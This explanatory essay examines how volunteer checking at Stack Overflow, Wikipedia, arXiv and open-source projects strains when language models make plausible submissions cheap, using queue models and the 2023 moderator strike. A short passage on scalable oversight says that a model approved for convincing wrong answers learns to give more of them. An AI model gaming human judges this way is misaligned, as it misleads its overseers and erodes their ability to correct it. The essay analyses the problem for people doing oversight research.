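# How volunteer verification breaks when plausible answers are cheap, and what this implies for scalable oversight

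## How volunteers check what strangers submit

Stack Overflow, Wikipedia, arXiv and most open-source software projects take submissions from strangers. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, and Wikipedia is an encyclopedia that its readers write. Scientists post preprints on arXiv, which are papers that usually have not yet been reviewed by a journal. An open-source project publishes its code and lets outsiders propose changes. In all four, volunteers do much of the checking, and contributors far outnumber them.

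A *submission* is anything a contributor offers for acceptance, such as an answer, article draft, preprint, bug report or code change. The *reviewer* is the person who decides whether to accept it, often called a patroller on Wikipedia, a moderator on arXiv and a maintainer in software projects. *Checking time* is how long a competent reviewer needs to reach a justified decision on one submission. *Reviewer capacity* is the number of submissions the available reviewers can check properly in a given period, and the *backlog* is the submissions still awaiting a decision. A *false accept* is the error of accepting a bad submission, and a *false reject* is the error of rejecting a good one.

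### Stack Overflow

An answer on Stack Overflow goes live as soon as its author posts it, and readers check it afterwards by voting it up or down. Its score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. Later readers take a high score as a recommendation, but it commits the community to fairly little, since further votes can lower it and other users can rewrite the answer. Upvotes also earn the author reputation points, which unlock privileges.

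By contrast, when a user with fewer than 2,000 points edits someone else's post, reviewers check the edit before it is applied. In general, two approvals apply it and two rejections discard it. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, collected 3.9 million of these edits from 2011 to May 2023, mostly before chatbots. Reviewers had rejected about 16% of them. In a random sample of 690 rejected edits, a little over half changed nothing of substance, and about a quarter would have introduced errors or other harm.

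Members handle the daily upkeep and report posts to the site's elected moderators only in exceptional cases, according to *Social Big Data Analytics of Consumer Choices* (2017). Software fills another queue with posts that look poor, and experienced users review them. The software relied on simple features of the text when Ponzanelli, Mocci and colleagues studied it in *Improving low quality stack overflow post detection* (2014). By adding measures of readability and of the author's standing in the community, they shortened the queue and removed good posts that had been put there by mistake. Surface form and track record were thus already being used for some of the screening that reviewers would otherwise have done.

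### Wikipedia

Most edits to Wikipedia also go live without prior review, and a fairly small core of very active editors does a disproportionate share of the maintenance, as Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*. New articles get a closer look through new pages patrol, in which experienced editors read articles that are already public, skipping only those by authors with a special trusted status. Under Wikipedia's new page reviewer guidelines, *Guidelines for granting*, a patroller should normally have 90 days' membership, at least 500 edits to articles and a good knowledge of policy.

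The instructions for Wikipedia's new pages patrol tell patrollers to look at any problems the software has flagged, look at the page's history, read the article, review at least a few of the listed sources, and then decide what to do. Reviewing the sources can include a *source check*, which means opening a cited source to see whether it contains the claim attributed to it. The instructions require only a spot check, and the standard is deliberately low. A page passes if it is "not entirely unsuitable for inclusion". Marking the page as reviewed makes it visible to outside search engines. A page can wait several months for review, according to Wikipedia's new pages patrol help page, *Help:NPR*, but people can read it on Wikipedia in the meantime. Editors can still propose deletion after a patroller has passed it.

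Volunteers at Wikipedia's Articles for Creation check drafts before publication. A newcomer writes a draft outside the main encyclopedia and submits it for review. *Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) describes three stages of review. The reviewer first looks for major policy violations such as copied text, then considers whether the topic is suitable for an article, and finally whether the draft is neutral and encyclopedic enough. Drafts that pass enter the encyclopedia. Reviewers declined most drafts, giving a reason, and newcomers could revise and resubmit them.

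Reviews were often quick, and Schneider and colleagues found that 65.5% came within a day of submission and 11% took longer than a week. Easy cases account for much of the speed. Joe Decker, a reviewer interviewed in the *WikiProject report* (2015) of The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, estimated that perhaps half of incoming drafts had severe problems and that reviewers dealt with those within a day. The hardest drafts, including some with "excellent potential", often took months. One or two dozen people probably did a good deal of the reviewing. Another reviewer attributed the longest waits to specialist topics, which few regular reviewers felt competent to judge.

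Reviewers also had a personal reason to decline. An approval that turned out badly was visible to other editors and drew criticism, whereas a decline only sent the draft back to its author. Schneider and colleagues concluded that rejecting was the safest choice for the reviewer, which makes false rejects more likely in doubtful cases.

### arXiv

arXiv's moderators are volunteers who hold the highest degree in their field, and they look at each paper before it becomes public. They ask whether it is research of scholarly interest, whether it has the form of a scholarly paper and which subject category it belongs in. They can move it to another category or decline it. They may also turn away work that they judge to be unoriginal, insignificant, falsified or plagiarised. None of this amounts to peer review, and moderators give authors no feedback. Acceptance does not certify that a proof holds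 or that an experiment would replicate.

An announced arXiv paper joins the permanent scholarly record, and arXiv will consider removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to post it. arXiv can also mark a paper as withdrawn for breaking its policies. Readers can easily mistake permanence for approval. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) separates two services that a journal combines when it accepts a paper. Technical validation establishes whether the paper meets a stated standard of correctness, consistency or reproducibility, and editorial endorsement is an accountable judgement that it is original and significant. Their model assumes that a repository provides neither service and only makes papers visible. That understates what arXiv's moderators do, but it is a fair guide to what readers may infer from finding a paper there.

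### Open-source software

To change an open-source program, an outsider opens a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code that a maintainer must accept before it takes effect. After accepting it, the maintainers have to keep the new code working, while the contributor gets the credit and may never return. Ashley Wolf of GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, described this imbalance in *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026).

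Strangers also send in reports of security flaws, which can take maintainers more work than code does. For example, under the policy of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, a private report goes to a handful of trusted people. One of them replies so that the reporter knows a human has seen it. The team then investigates the claim and either accepts it or rejects it with an explanation. If the team accepts the claim, it writes a fix and a public advisory, requests an entry in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities and prepares a release. For serious flaws, this work stays private until just before the release, because an attacker could use the details. Less serious flaws go to the public issue tracker.

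The *confirmed rate* is the share of submitted reports that turn out to be valid. A low rate wastes the team's time, because the team has to investigate a report before it can know whether the flaw is real. A false reject is worse here than on Wikipedia, where a good draft can be resubmitted later, because it leaves every user of the software exposed in the meantime.

### Effort as a filter

None of these systems ever had the capacity to check everything thoroughly. They coped partly because plausible submissions were hard to produce. People generally had to know something about memory to write a convincing answer about a memory leak, and reviewers could quickly dismiss most answers from people who knew nothing. In the days of mailing lists, according to GitHub, a new contributor had to subscribe, learn the project's customs, format the change correctly and explain why it mattered. That effort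 selected for people who had engaged with the project, but it didn't guarantee quality, and it also kept out people who might have been useful.

The effort of preparing a submission used to filter out some of them without any written rule. Communities can also filter deliberately with an *intake rule*, which limits who may submit, what they may submit, or how often, and applies before anyone reads the content. For example, GitHub lets a project accept pull requests only from existing collaborators.

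Michael Spence's 1973 signalling model is economists' standard account of why effort carries information. In the model, an act that takes effort separates able people from less able ones if it is easier for the able ones, because then only they find it worth doing. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small coding jobs and attach a short written proposal. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement and used click data to measure how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved the applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers were right to value tailoring, since it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the job would end successfully.

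After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success among the people they hired. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market with no written signal. Employers in that market hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on a model of paid work and shouldn't be applied to volunteers, but the mechanism requires only that good writing takes less effort for people who know the subject.

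Scientific prose showed a similar pattern. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the complexity of the writing in preprints posted since 2023 on arXiv and two other repositories with whether a peer-reviewed venue had published them by June 2024. They sorted the preprints with an *AI detector*, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. More complex writing went with better odds of publication when the detector found no sign of AI help, but with worse odds when it did. The cut-off date is a weakness, because a good paper can easily take longer to reach a journal, and a detector that uses only abstracts will misclassify some authors. But the reversal also appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference, which publication delays don't affect.

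Fluency was never strong evidence of competence, and how much reviewers lose without it is less clear than these reversals suggest. In experiments on hiring and start-up investing by Cowgill and colleagues, reviewed in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), applicants' access to ChatGPT cut screening accuracy by a moderate 4 to 9%. The same review includes a field experiment with an older, non-generative writing aid. Jobseekers who had it were hired more often and at higher pay, and their employers appeared no less happy with them, so some people held back by clumsy prose were evidently good at the job.

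Bichler and Gopal show that even a modest preference for polish among reviewers can lead authors to do less substantive work. In their model, an author divides effort between substance, *x*, and presentation, *y*, and the chance of endorsement is *e*(*c* + *ax* + *by*), where *e* is the intensity of expert assessment, *c* is a baseline, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly reviewers respond to substance and to polish. Compared with a platform that only validates papers technically, expert review increases substantive work if and only if the ratio *b*/*a* stays below a threshold that depends on how hard the work is for authors. When presentation becomes easier, the threshold falls, as long as competition for research resources stays the same. Expert review can therefore go from encouraging substantive work to discouraging it even if reviewers judge papers exactly as before. Bichler and Gopal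 prove this for their model but do not test it against the arrival of AI.

The communities were already strained before ChatGPT. On 8 December 2022, eight days after its release, Wikipedia's notice on waiting drafts listed 3,270 pending submissions and a wait of three months or more (Wikipedia, 2022). Almost none of that backlog can have come from the chatbot. Software projects had also long needed formal triage for bug reports, and automated scanners were sending them large numbers of low-value findings years before language models could write.

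### Cheap generation and the interest for AI oversight

A language model can now produce a tailored answer, a draft with footnotes or a pull request in seconds, but the reviewer still has to run the code, open the sources or follow the argument. As Wolf put it for GitHub, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." Software now does more of the routine technical checks, but judgements that need an expert take little or no less time than before. Reviewers also can't reject as many bad submissions at a glance, because fewer of them look bad. They may fall back on who the author is. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to lean more on pedigree and institution. In the Stack Overflow data of Shanto and colleagues, a user's past acceptance rate, which a capable newcomer doesn't have, separated accepted edits from rejected ones better than any feature of the edit itself.

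Developers of AI systems have a similar difficulty. They train models partly on people's judgements of the models' output, and those judgements become less reliable as the work gets longer or harder. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people judge and train AI systems on work too long or difficult for them to check unaided. A human judge's error matters more here than on a website, because a model that earns approval for convincing wrong answers learns to give more of them. Researchers mostly study these methods in small experiments, on tasks whose answers they already know. The volunteer communities have spent years making real decisions, under time pressure, about submissions whose quality often became clear only later, and much of the record is public. curl, for example, publishes every security report once its team has dealt with it, including those that turned out to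 be wrong.

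## The arithmetic of a checking queue

This simple model relates submissions, checking time and reviewer capacity, using fictional numbers. Suppose that *L* submissions arrive each week, each takes *t* hours to check, and *N* reviewers each give *h* hours a week. Checking takes *Lt* hours a week and the team has *Nh*, so the load is *Lt*/(*Nh*). Capacity is *Nh*/*t*, the number of weekly submissions at which the load equals 1.

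Seven reviewers who each give four hours a week have 28 hours between them. If each check takes three hours, they can decide 9.33 submissions a week. If ten arrive, the backlog grows by two-thirds of a submission a week, or about 35 a year. Hardly anyone would notice in the first month. By the end of the year, clearing the backlog would take the whole team almost four weeks, and nearly 40 new submissions would arrive in the meantime.

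When plausible answers are easier to generate, *L* rises. *t* can rise too, because reviewers can reject fewer submissions at a glance. If the average check grows from 3 hours to 3.5, capacity falls from 9.33 to 8 checks a week, with the same people working the same hours.

### Delay before capacity is reached

Submitters start to wait well before the load reaches 1. In the simplest queue formula, the mean time from submission to the end of the check is 1/(capacity − *L*).

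| Submissions a week | Load | Mean time to a decision | Average number undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 1.3 days | 0.75 |
| 6 | 64% | 2.1 days | 1.8 |
| 8 | 86% | 5.3 days | 6 |
| 9 | 96% | 3 weeks | 27 |
| 9.2 | 99% | 7.5 weeks | 69 |

Going from four submissions a week to eight adds four days to the wait, and going from eight to nine adds more than two weeks. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, which summarises a model of journal review, calls this a capacity cliff. It happens because submissions arrive unevenly. A team with spare hours clears a busy week's surplus in the next quiet week, but when a team is near its limit, most of that surplus remains when the next busy week comes.

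The formula assumes that submissions arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that the team works like a single reviewer handling one submission at a time. Taking the oldest or the newest submission first does not change the average, as Virtamo notes in *Queueing Theory*.

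The single-reviewer assumption underestimates delay when there are few submissions. A volunteer who gives four hours a week needs three-quarters of a week to finish a three-hour check alone. With seven volunteers working separately, the mean time from submission to finished check is about 5.3 days at four submissions a week and 3.4 weeks at nine. Delay still rises steeply near capacity. Bichler and Gopal use the single-reviewer formula for the human stage of journal review, but their results depend only on delay rising as spare capacity shrinks.

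Uneven checking times lengthen the wait further. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula in which the wait before checking starts is proportional to (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c*² is the variance of checking times divided by the square of their mean. The exponential case has *c*² = 1. If a few very hard submissions raise *c*² to 3 while the mean stays at three hours, the wait at nine submissions a week doubles from 2.9 weeks to 5.8.

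In their example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation. With AI help it takes 0.85 hours on average, but the reviewer sometimes misses errors that later take a long time to repair. When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, these long repairs make waits longer in the AI-assisted queue than in the manual one. Above that rate, the manual queue is so close to its limit that the lower average matters more than the occasional long repair.

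### The cost of a true finding

For security reports, the team mainly wants to know how many hours it spends per real flaw. That figure is *t*/*p*, where *p* is the confirmed rate. At three hours a check, a confirmed rate of 15% means 20 hours per real flaw, and 5% means 60 hours, more than two weeks of the whole team's time. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) puts the valid share at curl at about 5% by July 2025. A ten-point drop matters much less when most reports are good. Going from 90% to 80% adds only 25 minutes per real flaw.

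A confirmed report also needs a repair. If that takes *r* hours, each incoming report takes *t* + *pr* hours on average. Suppose *r* is 10 and six reports arrive each week. The team then needs 21 hours a week if 5% of reports are confirmed, 27 hours at 15% and 48 hours at 50%, but it has 28 hours available. At 50%, the team spends 16 hours per repaired flaw, down from 70 at 5%, but it is badly overloaded. Removing false reports reduces the workload, but replacing them with true ones increases it.

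Bartolucci and Vivo derive a similar formula, but the extra work in their model comes from errors that reviewers missed. In that model, no matter how fast the AI produces its draft, it relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected repair time is less than the time to do the task by hand.

### What a reviewer of fixed accuracy lets through

Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of good submissions and 10% of bad ones. If 50 of 100 submissions are good, the reviewer accepts 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 10% of the accepted items are bad. If only 10 are good, the same reviewer, with the same accuracy, accepts 9 good ones and 9 bad ones, so half of the accepted items are bad. To bring that share back to 10% while still accepting 90% of good submissions, the reviewer would have to accept only about 1.1% of bad ones.

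The same thing happens if the amount of good work stays constant while bad work increases. With 50 good submissions and 450 bad ones, the reviewer accepts 45 of each. False rejects also become harder to find, because the five good submissions turned away are now among 410 rejections instead of 50. A team would see the bad share rise if it re-checked a random sample of accepted items, but would see no change if it only tested its reviewers' accuracy.

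Bichler and Gopal generalize this. With *G* good and *B* bad submissions under review, the share of accepted items that are good is *G*/(*G* + *ψB*), where *ψ* is the acceptance rate for bad items divided by the rate for good ones. Here *ψ* is 1/9. In their model, authors also respond to this share. As it falls, acceptance is worth less to good authors, and some stop submitting, which lowers the share further. This can end in a sudden collapse, because beyond a certain volume of accepted bad submissions, no level of participation by good authors is sustainable.

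Better accuracy may not offset higher volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half. It also cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Reviewers who see mostly bad submissions, as in the earlier example, may therefore catch more than 90% of them, but they would probably also reject more good ones.

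### When submitting pays

The calculations so far treat *L* as given, but it depends on what submitters expect. Submitting is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance times the reward exceeds the cost of producing the submission. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) builds a model of journals on this condition. If publication is worth five times what it costs an author to submit, authors submit whenever they see at least a 20% chance of acceptance. If it is worth ten times the cost, a 10% chance is enough. Only the ratio of reward to cost matters, so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the reward.

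Suppose acceptance is worth 20 hours of a submitter's time. The reviewer above accepts one bad submission in ten, so a bad submission is worth two hours to its author on average. An author weighing time against return would not spend eight hours making one look convincing. If a language model cuts the work to six minutes, the expected return is twenty times the time spent. Better checking alone would remove the incentive only if the reviewer accepted fewer than one bad submission in 200.

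Honest submitters can add to the load too. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models programmes that pay outsiders for valid security reports. In the model, a participant earns a bounty for each valid report and loses nothing for an invalid one. Verifying their own findings takes time and earns them nothing, so participants do best by skipping it and leaving the checking to the organisation.

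This was a practical problem before language models. Laszka and colleagues report that Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes as invalid between January 2013 and June 2015. At its competitor HackerOne, the share fell from 54% to about 25% after the company let programmes require a good record of valid reports and limit how often a person could submit. The fall is large, but the figures are HackerOne's own and there is no comparison group.

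Submitters' choices and reviewers' accuracy also affect each other. In the model of Bergstrom and Gross, a rise in submissions forces editors to overwork their best reviewers or recruit weaker ones. Decisions get noisier, which gives weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so more authors submit. This feedback makes any initial rise in submissions larger and slower to fade, though Bergstrom and Gross doubt that it would continue until everyone submits everything.

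### Four kinds of response

A team can lower its load by reducing *L*, reducing *t* or increasing *Nh*. Reducing *t* covers two different responses, because a shorter check may be as good as the old one or worse. The four kinds of response are therefore fewer arrivals, faster checks, more reviewers and lower standards. Many real measures combine several of them.

An intake rule that reduces arrivals from ten to eight a week cuts the mean time to a decision to 5.3 days. Journals have been trying caps and fees. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) reports that *The Accounting Review* now allows each author eight first-round submissions in any 24 months, and that *California Management Review* introduced a fee in September 2026 because its caps had not been enough.

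A cap on submissions can also improve the quality of what reviewers receive. In Lawford's model, an author with ten manuscripts who may submit only two picks the best two. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, those two average 0.86, against 0.5 for all ten. With 20 manuscripts to choose from, the best two average 0.93, so under a cap, making manuscripts easier to produce raises the quality of what reviewers see. This depends on authors being able to rank their own work, and there is some evidence that they can. Lawford cites a study of a large machine-learning conference in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors are much worse at estimating their chances of acceptance. At another computer science conference, the median author expected a 70% chance, when about 25% of papers got in. A cap also has to apply to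 each person rather than each account, which is difficult to enforce where anyone can open a second account.

Unlike a cap, a fee lets authors submit more in an unusually good year. At the same total review load, a fee works better than a cap if it burdens all authors equally, but if the burden differs enough between them, it can shut some out completely. The papers it deters may also be submitted elsewhere. Fourie (2026) points out in *The Price of Submission* that a rejected manuscript usually goes to another journal. A fee at one journal therefore reduces total refereeing only if authors give up, try fewer journals, or move to ones that ask for fewer reports.

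Intake rules can drive away the people a project most wants. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models deposits, submission caps and demands for a working demonstration as a cost of taking part. In its main calibration, raising that cost shrinks the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the software company's total costs rise by about 9%, because attackers don't face the added cost and find more flaws first. The loss shrinks as processing gets more expensive, and above a certain processing cost the company saves money overall. That threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from a break-in, so a strict rule that suits a minor piece of software could be a mistake for software that millions of people rely on.

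Faster checks increase capacity. Cutting *t* from 3 hours to 2.4 raises it to 11.67 a week, which makes the mean time 4.2 days at ten arrivals a week. But Bichler and Gopal show that delay falls only if the hours saved exceed the hours that any extra submissions take up. Software that finds technical errors also doesn't filter out papers that are correct but trivial, so a better error checker will relieve reviewers very little if easier generation mostly adds papers of that kind. Screening may also deter submitters who expect it to catch them.

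Better AI helps producers more easily than it helps checkers, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026). One person with a better generator can produce many more plausible items, but someone still has to apply a better checker to each of them. Automating part of the checking still increases the share of output that gets checked. In an illustration from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), software can check a fifth of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked.

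Two more reviewers would raise the example team's capacity to 12 and bring the mean time to 3.5 days, but reviewers are hard to find. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) cites data from a large journal submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the number accepted may hardly have changed, and much of the fall in the acceptance rate may have nothing to do with AI. Paying reviewers could attract more of them, but Bergstrom and Gross warn that people who review out of duty may withdraw if they think the fee undervalues their work.

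Teams that do none of these things usually lower their standards, often without deciding to. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that businesses using AI agents will do the same, using unchecked work and letting hidden risks build up when checking gets expensive relative to production. In the example, passing two of every ten submissions unread relieves the queue as much as refusing two would, but if half of all submissions are good, it raises the bad share of accepted items from 10% to 23%. Refusing two unread keeps bad work out but also turns away good work.

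It can be rational for a reviewer to lower their standards. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so a reviewer with a long queue skips items that look fairly safe and spends less time on the others. When they made risky drafts more common in one simulation, the reviewer became less strict, checking a draft only if its apparent chance of error reached 33%, up from 11%.

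### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a fixed supply of reviewer hours, but volunteers tire and quit. At nine submissions a week, the team of seven takes an average of three weeks to get through each one. If one member leaves, capacity drops to eight submissions a week and the backlog grows by one every week. The extra strain may then lead someone else to quit. Achim offers a different reason for leaving. Reviewers in his model give more time when they expect it to contribute more to science. Once papers become easy enough to produce, weak researchers can imitate strong ones more easily, so more scrutiny goes to weak work and reviewers give less time. This theoretical result holds even when editors assign reviewers as well as they can.

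Reviewers who stay may put in less effort. In *Buying the Right to Monitor*, Hakobyan (2026) finds that when reviewers can have AI write a plausible report for them, their effort collapses abruptly once the AI is good enough. A team could then keep its queue short while checking very little.

The confirmed rate includes duplicates, which are correct reports of flaws the team already knows about. If half the confirmed reports in the 15% example are duplicates, each new flaw takes 40 hours of checking instead of 20, or somewhat less than 40 if reviewers recognise repeats quickly. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of a bounty platform during the COVID-19 pandemic, which found that an influx of researchers led to a disproportionate rise in valid duplicates. People running similar AI tools on the same code would probably produce even more.

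Submitters also adapt. Some revise and try again, as newcomers to Wikipedia may do with a declined draft. Suppose eight new submissions arrive each week, reviewers reject 70% of everything they check, and half of the rejected items come back each time. The team would have to decide about 12.3 items a week to keep up, but it can manage only 9.33. When it works at full capacity, resubmissions bring total arrivals to about 11.3 a week, so a team that seemed to have spare capacity falls behind by about two items a week. Other submitters give up when the queue is long, so a real backlog may level off instead of growing forever as it does in the model. Fourie treats waiting as part of the burden of submitting. Like a fee, it deters the people who value the attempt least, and their work isn't necessarily the worst. A long wait may be harder on someone who spent months on a paper and badly needs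 an answer than on someone who generated a submission in six minutes.

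## Judging answers on Stack Overflow

In early December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's moderators temporarily banned answers written with it. Their announcement, which the software developer Willison (2022) quoted on his blog, said that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but typically looked as if they might be good, and that people without the knowledge or will to verify them were posting them by the thousand. Recognising a bad answer often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject, so the thousands of posts had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure".

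Many of the people posting were newcomers who wanted reputation points quickly, according to *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 14 members and staff of Stack Overflow and its sister sites and analysed 2,070 of their messages.

### Why votes, queues and flags failed

The first person to read an answer is often the asker, who asked because they didn't know. They can run the suggested code, but code that works once may fail on other inputs or have side effects. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) compared the wording of 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers. Many of ChatGPT's included assurances such as "this will certainly fix it", while people more often warned of side effects. In a small user study for the same paper, programmers overlooked wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. Such readers will upvote many wrong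 answers. Knowledgeable voters could correct the scores later, but thousands of extra answers leave fewer of them to check each one.

The review queue for poor posts didn't help much either. A fluent, neatly formatted answer shows few of the surface signs that get a post sent there, so most wrong answers of this kind would never have reached the queue.

Any member who notices a suspicious answer can flag it, but the moderator who then reviews it may not know the programming language. Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow moderators strike over limited authority to remove AI-generated content* reports that the site had 24 elected moderators at the time of the 2023 strike. If 3,000 suspect answers each needed ten minutes of careful reading, the work would take 500 hours, or about 21 hours per moderator. Deleting a bad answer also doesn't stop its author from posting another a minute later.

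So the moderators started judging users. Under the ban, they had to decide whether someone had posted text from ChatGPT, but not whether any particular answer was right. Looking for patterns across a user's posts, such as long answers on unrelated subjects a few minutes apart, takes much less time than checking each answer. One suspension can also stop dozens of answers, and for a while moderators could go straight to a 30-day suspension.

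The ban restricted what users could submit, and by design it excluded some acceptable answers. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reported that users faced sanctions even if the post would normally have been acceptable. The rule's weakness was that a moderator who knows the subject can show that an answer is wrong, but can rarely prove that a chatbot wrote it.

### The dispute over identifying AI text

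Stack Overflow is the largest of more than 170 sites in the Stack Exchange network, all run by one company. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators across the network to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in nearly all cases. Stack Exchange (2023) published the full text two months later. Moderators could accept as evidence only an author's freely given admission or obvious leftovers, such as ChatGPT mentioning its knowledge cut-off date. They could no longer rely on AI detectors, writing style or the timing of answers, or go straight to 30-day suspensions.

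The company feared that moderators were suspending innocent people. In its own test, detectors wrongly flagged about a third of posts written before ChatGPT existed. Relative to their share of participation, users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as expected and users in India 1.75 times as many, compared with 0.6 times in the United States. The company suspected that detectors were mistaking non-native speakers' English for a chatbot's, and that people had learned from detectors what AI text supposedly sounds like. Its vice president of community, Philippe Beaudette, also reported a steep rise in suspensions of users who had posted little or nothing before, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023).

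Striking moderators replied that detectors had never played a large part in their decisions. The country figures were also ambiguous because, as a commenter on the published instruction pointed out, people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more. That would weaken the charge of bias, but if people who struggled with English used ChatGPT to polish answers they had worked out themselves, even accurate enforcement would have affected them most.

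The instruction still let moderators suspend people who repeatedly posted poor answers. Such suspensions are easier to justify to the person suspended, but they require the detailed reading that moderators had been unable to keep up with.

Soon after the strike began, the company gave moderators more data. Users had begun pasting large blocks of text into answers much more often after ChatGPT's release, but the rate had returned to its old level by about May 2023, although the ban may have helped lower it. Suspensions had not fallen as fast, and when users appealed, staff often couldn't substantiate the grounds. One striking moderator countered that the company hadn't identified any confirmed wrongful suspensions. Usually only the author knew how an answer had been written, so both statements can be true, and neither side could calculate how often moderators were wrong.

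The strike began on 5 June. Within four days, well over 1,100 people had signed its open letter, including more than 100 of the network's 538 moderators. The company told IT Brew that this was a small number of moderators, about 22%. But Tech Newsday reported that 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 moderators were taking part, and a co-author of the letter said the strikers included most of the network's busiest teams. Volunteers also switched off SmokeDetector, a tool they had built to catch spam, and spam then often stayed up for half an hour or more.

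The strike was only partly about AI. Wu and colleagues trace it to years of declining trust, especially after the company removed a well-known moderator without warning in 2019. In 2023 members were also angry that the company had paused the release of free copies of the sites' content, and that it had shown the public a milder version of the instruction than moderators received. A former moderator thought the same AI problem wouldn't have caused a strike in 2015. The strike is therefore weak evidence that bad AI answers alone make reviewers stop work, but it does show how suddenly a site can lose reviewer hours when volunteers no longer trust the company that runs it.

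Negotiators reached an agreement on 2 August 2023. A few days later Stack Exchange withdrew the instruction, and Beaudette apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. Under the interim policy, moderators could act on one strong sign of AI authorship or several weak ones, and had to be able to explain a decision if staff asked. The policy was to apply until a working group of moderators, staff and others had prepared a permanent one. The moderators' negotiators asked the company to keep the list of signs secret, because publishing it would help people evade detection. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing how reliable the signs are. The agreement did not clear the backlog of flags, and a member involved in the negotiations warned that new flags might wait a long time because so many were already open.

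The ban on posting AI-generated answers outlasted the dispute, though *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "imperfectly enforced". Meanwhile, the company partnered with OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, in 2024 to bring the site's content into OpenAI's models, and in 2025 it launched AI Assist, its own chatbot for programming questions.

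### What the ban changed

AI-assisted text kept appearing under the ban. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) tracked words typical of language models in 3.8 million answers and found that they became more common on sites where answers involve more code. Among 9,573 people who had posted regularly both before and after ChatGPT's release, the increase was about 60% as large, though statistically significant on only one measure. Newcomers chasing points therefore can't account for all of it. Some regulars may have used a model only to tidy their prose, or picked up its vocabulary from reading.

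The same study compared a copy of the database from September 2023 with one from April 2024. Of 3.55 million answers posted between January 2019 and August 2023, only 4,663 had disappeared, and 1,867 of those dated from after ChatGPT's release. On code-heavy sites, the deleted answers from after the release used AI-typical words at nearly twice the rate of those that stayed, so AI text seems to have been deleted disproportionately often. But the comparison misses everything deleted before September 2023, including during the months of heaviest enforcement, when the company called the amount of content removed for AI use "truly astounding".

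In *Unraveling the Impact*, the main study of the ban's effects, published in *Information Systems Research*, Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a programming forum on Reddit. They measured how much each forum had changed after the ban and attributed the difference between those changes to the ban. Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more complex in language and more positive in tone relative to AskProgramming's, and they received more upvotes. Their explanation is that contributors who can't use AI put more effort into showing what they know.

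The study's main analysis, which covers language and votes, shows no discernible effect on the questions people asked. A separate count of posts shows a noticeable fall in the number of questions. Together, these results suggest that people wrote questions much as before but posted fewer of them. The numbers of answers and first-time contributors also fell.

The ban probably did not cause all of this. It came less than a week after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison isolates the ban's effect only if ChatGPT itself would have changed both forums equally. Evidence from elsewhere on Reddit makes that unlikely. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the communities it studied, while estimates of the fall on Stack Overflow are far larger. Many of the posts may therefore be missing because people switched to ChatGPT and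 would have left even without a ban.

Upvotes may also have risen because poor answers were deleted, which raises the average for those that remain. Upvotes also reflect readers' opinions, and readers had trouble spotting ChatGPT's mistakes. More votes for longer and more complex answers therefore don't show that those answers were more accurate.

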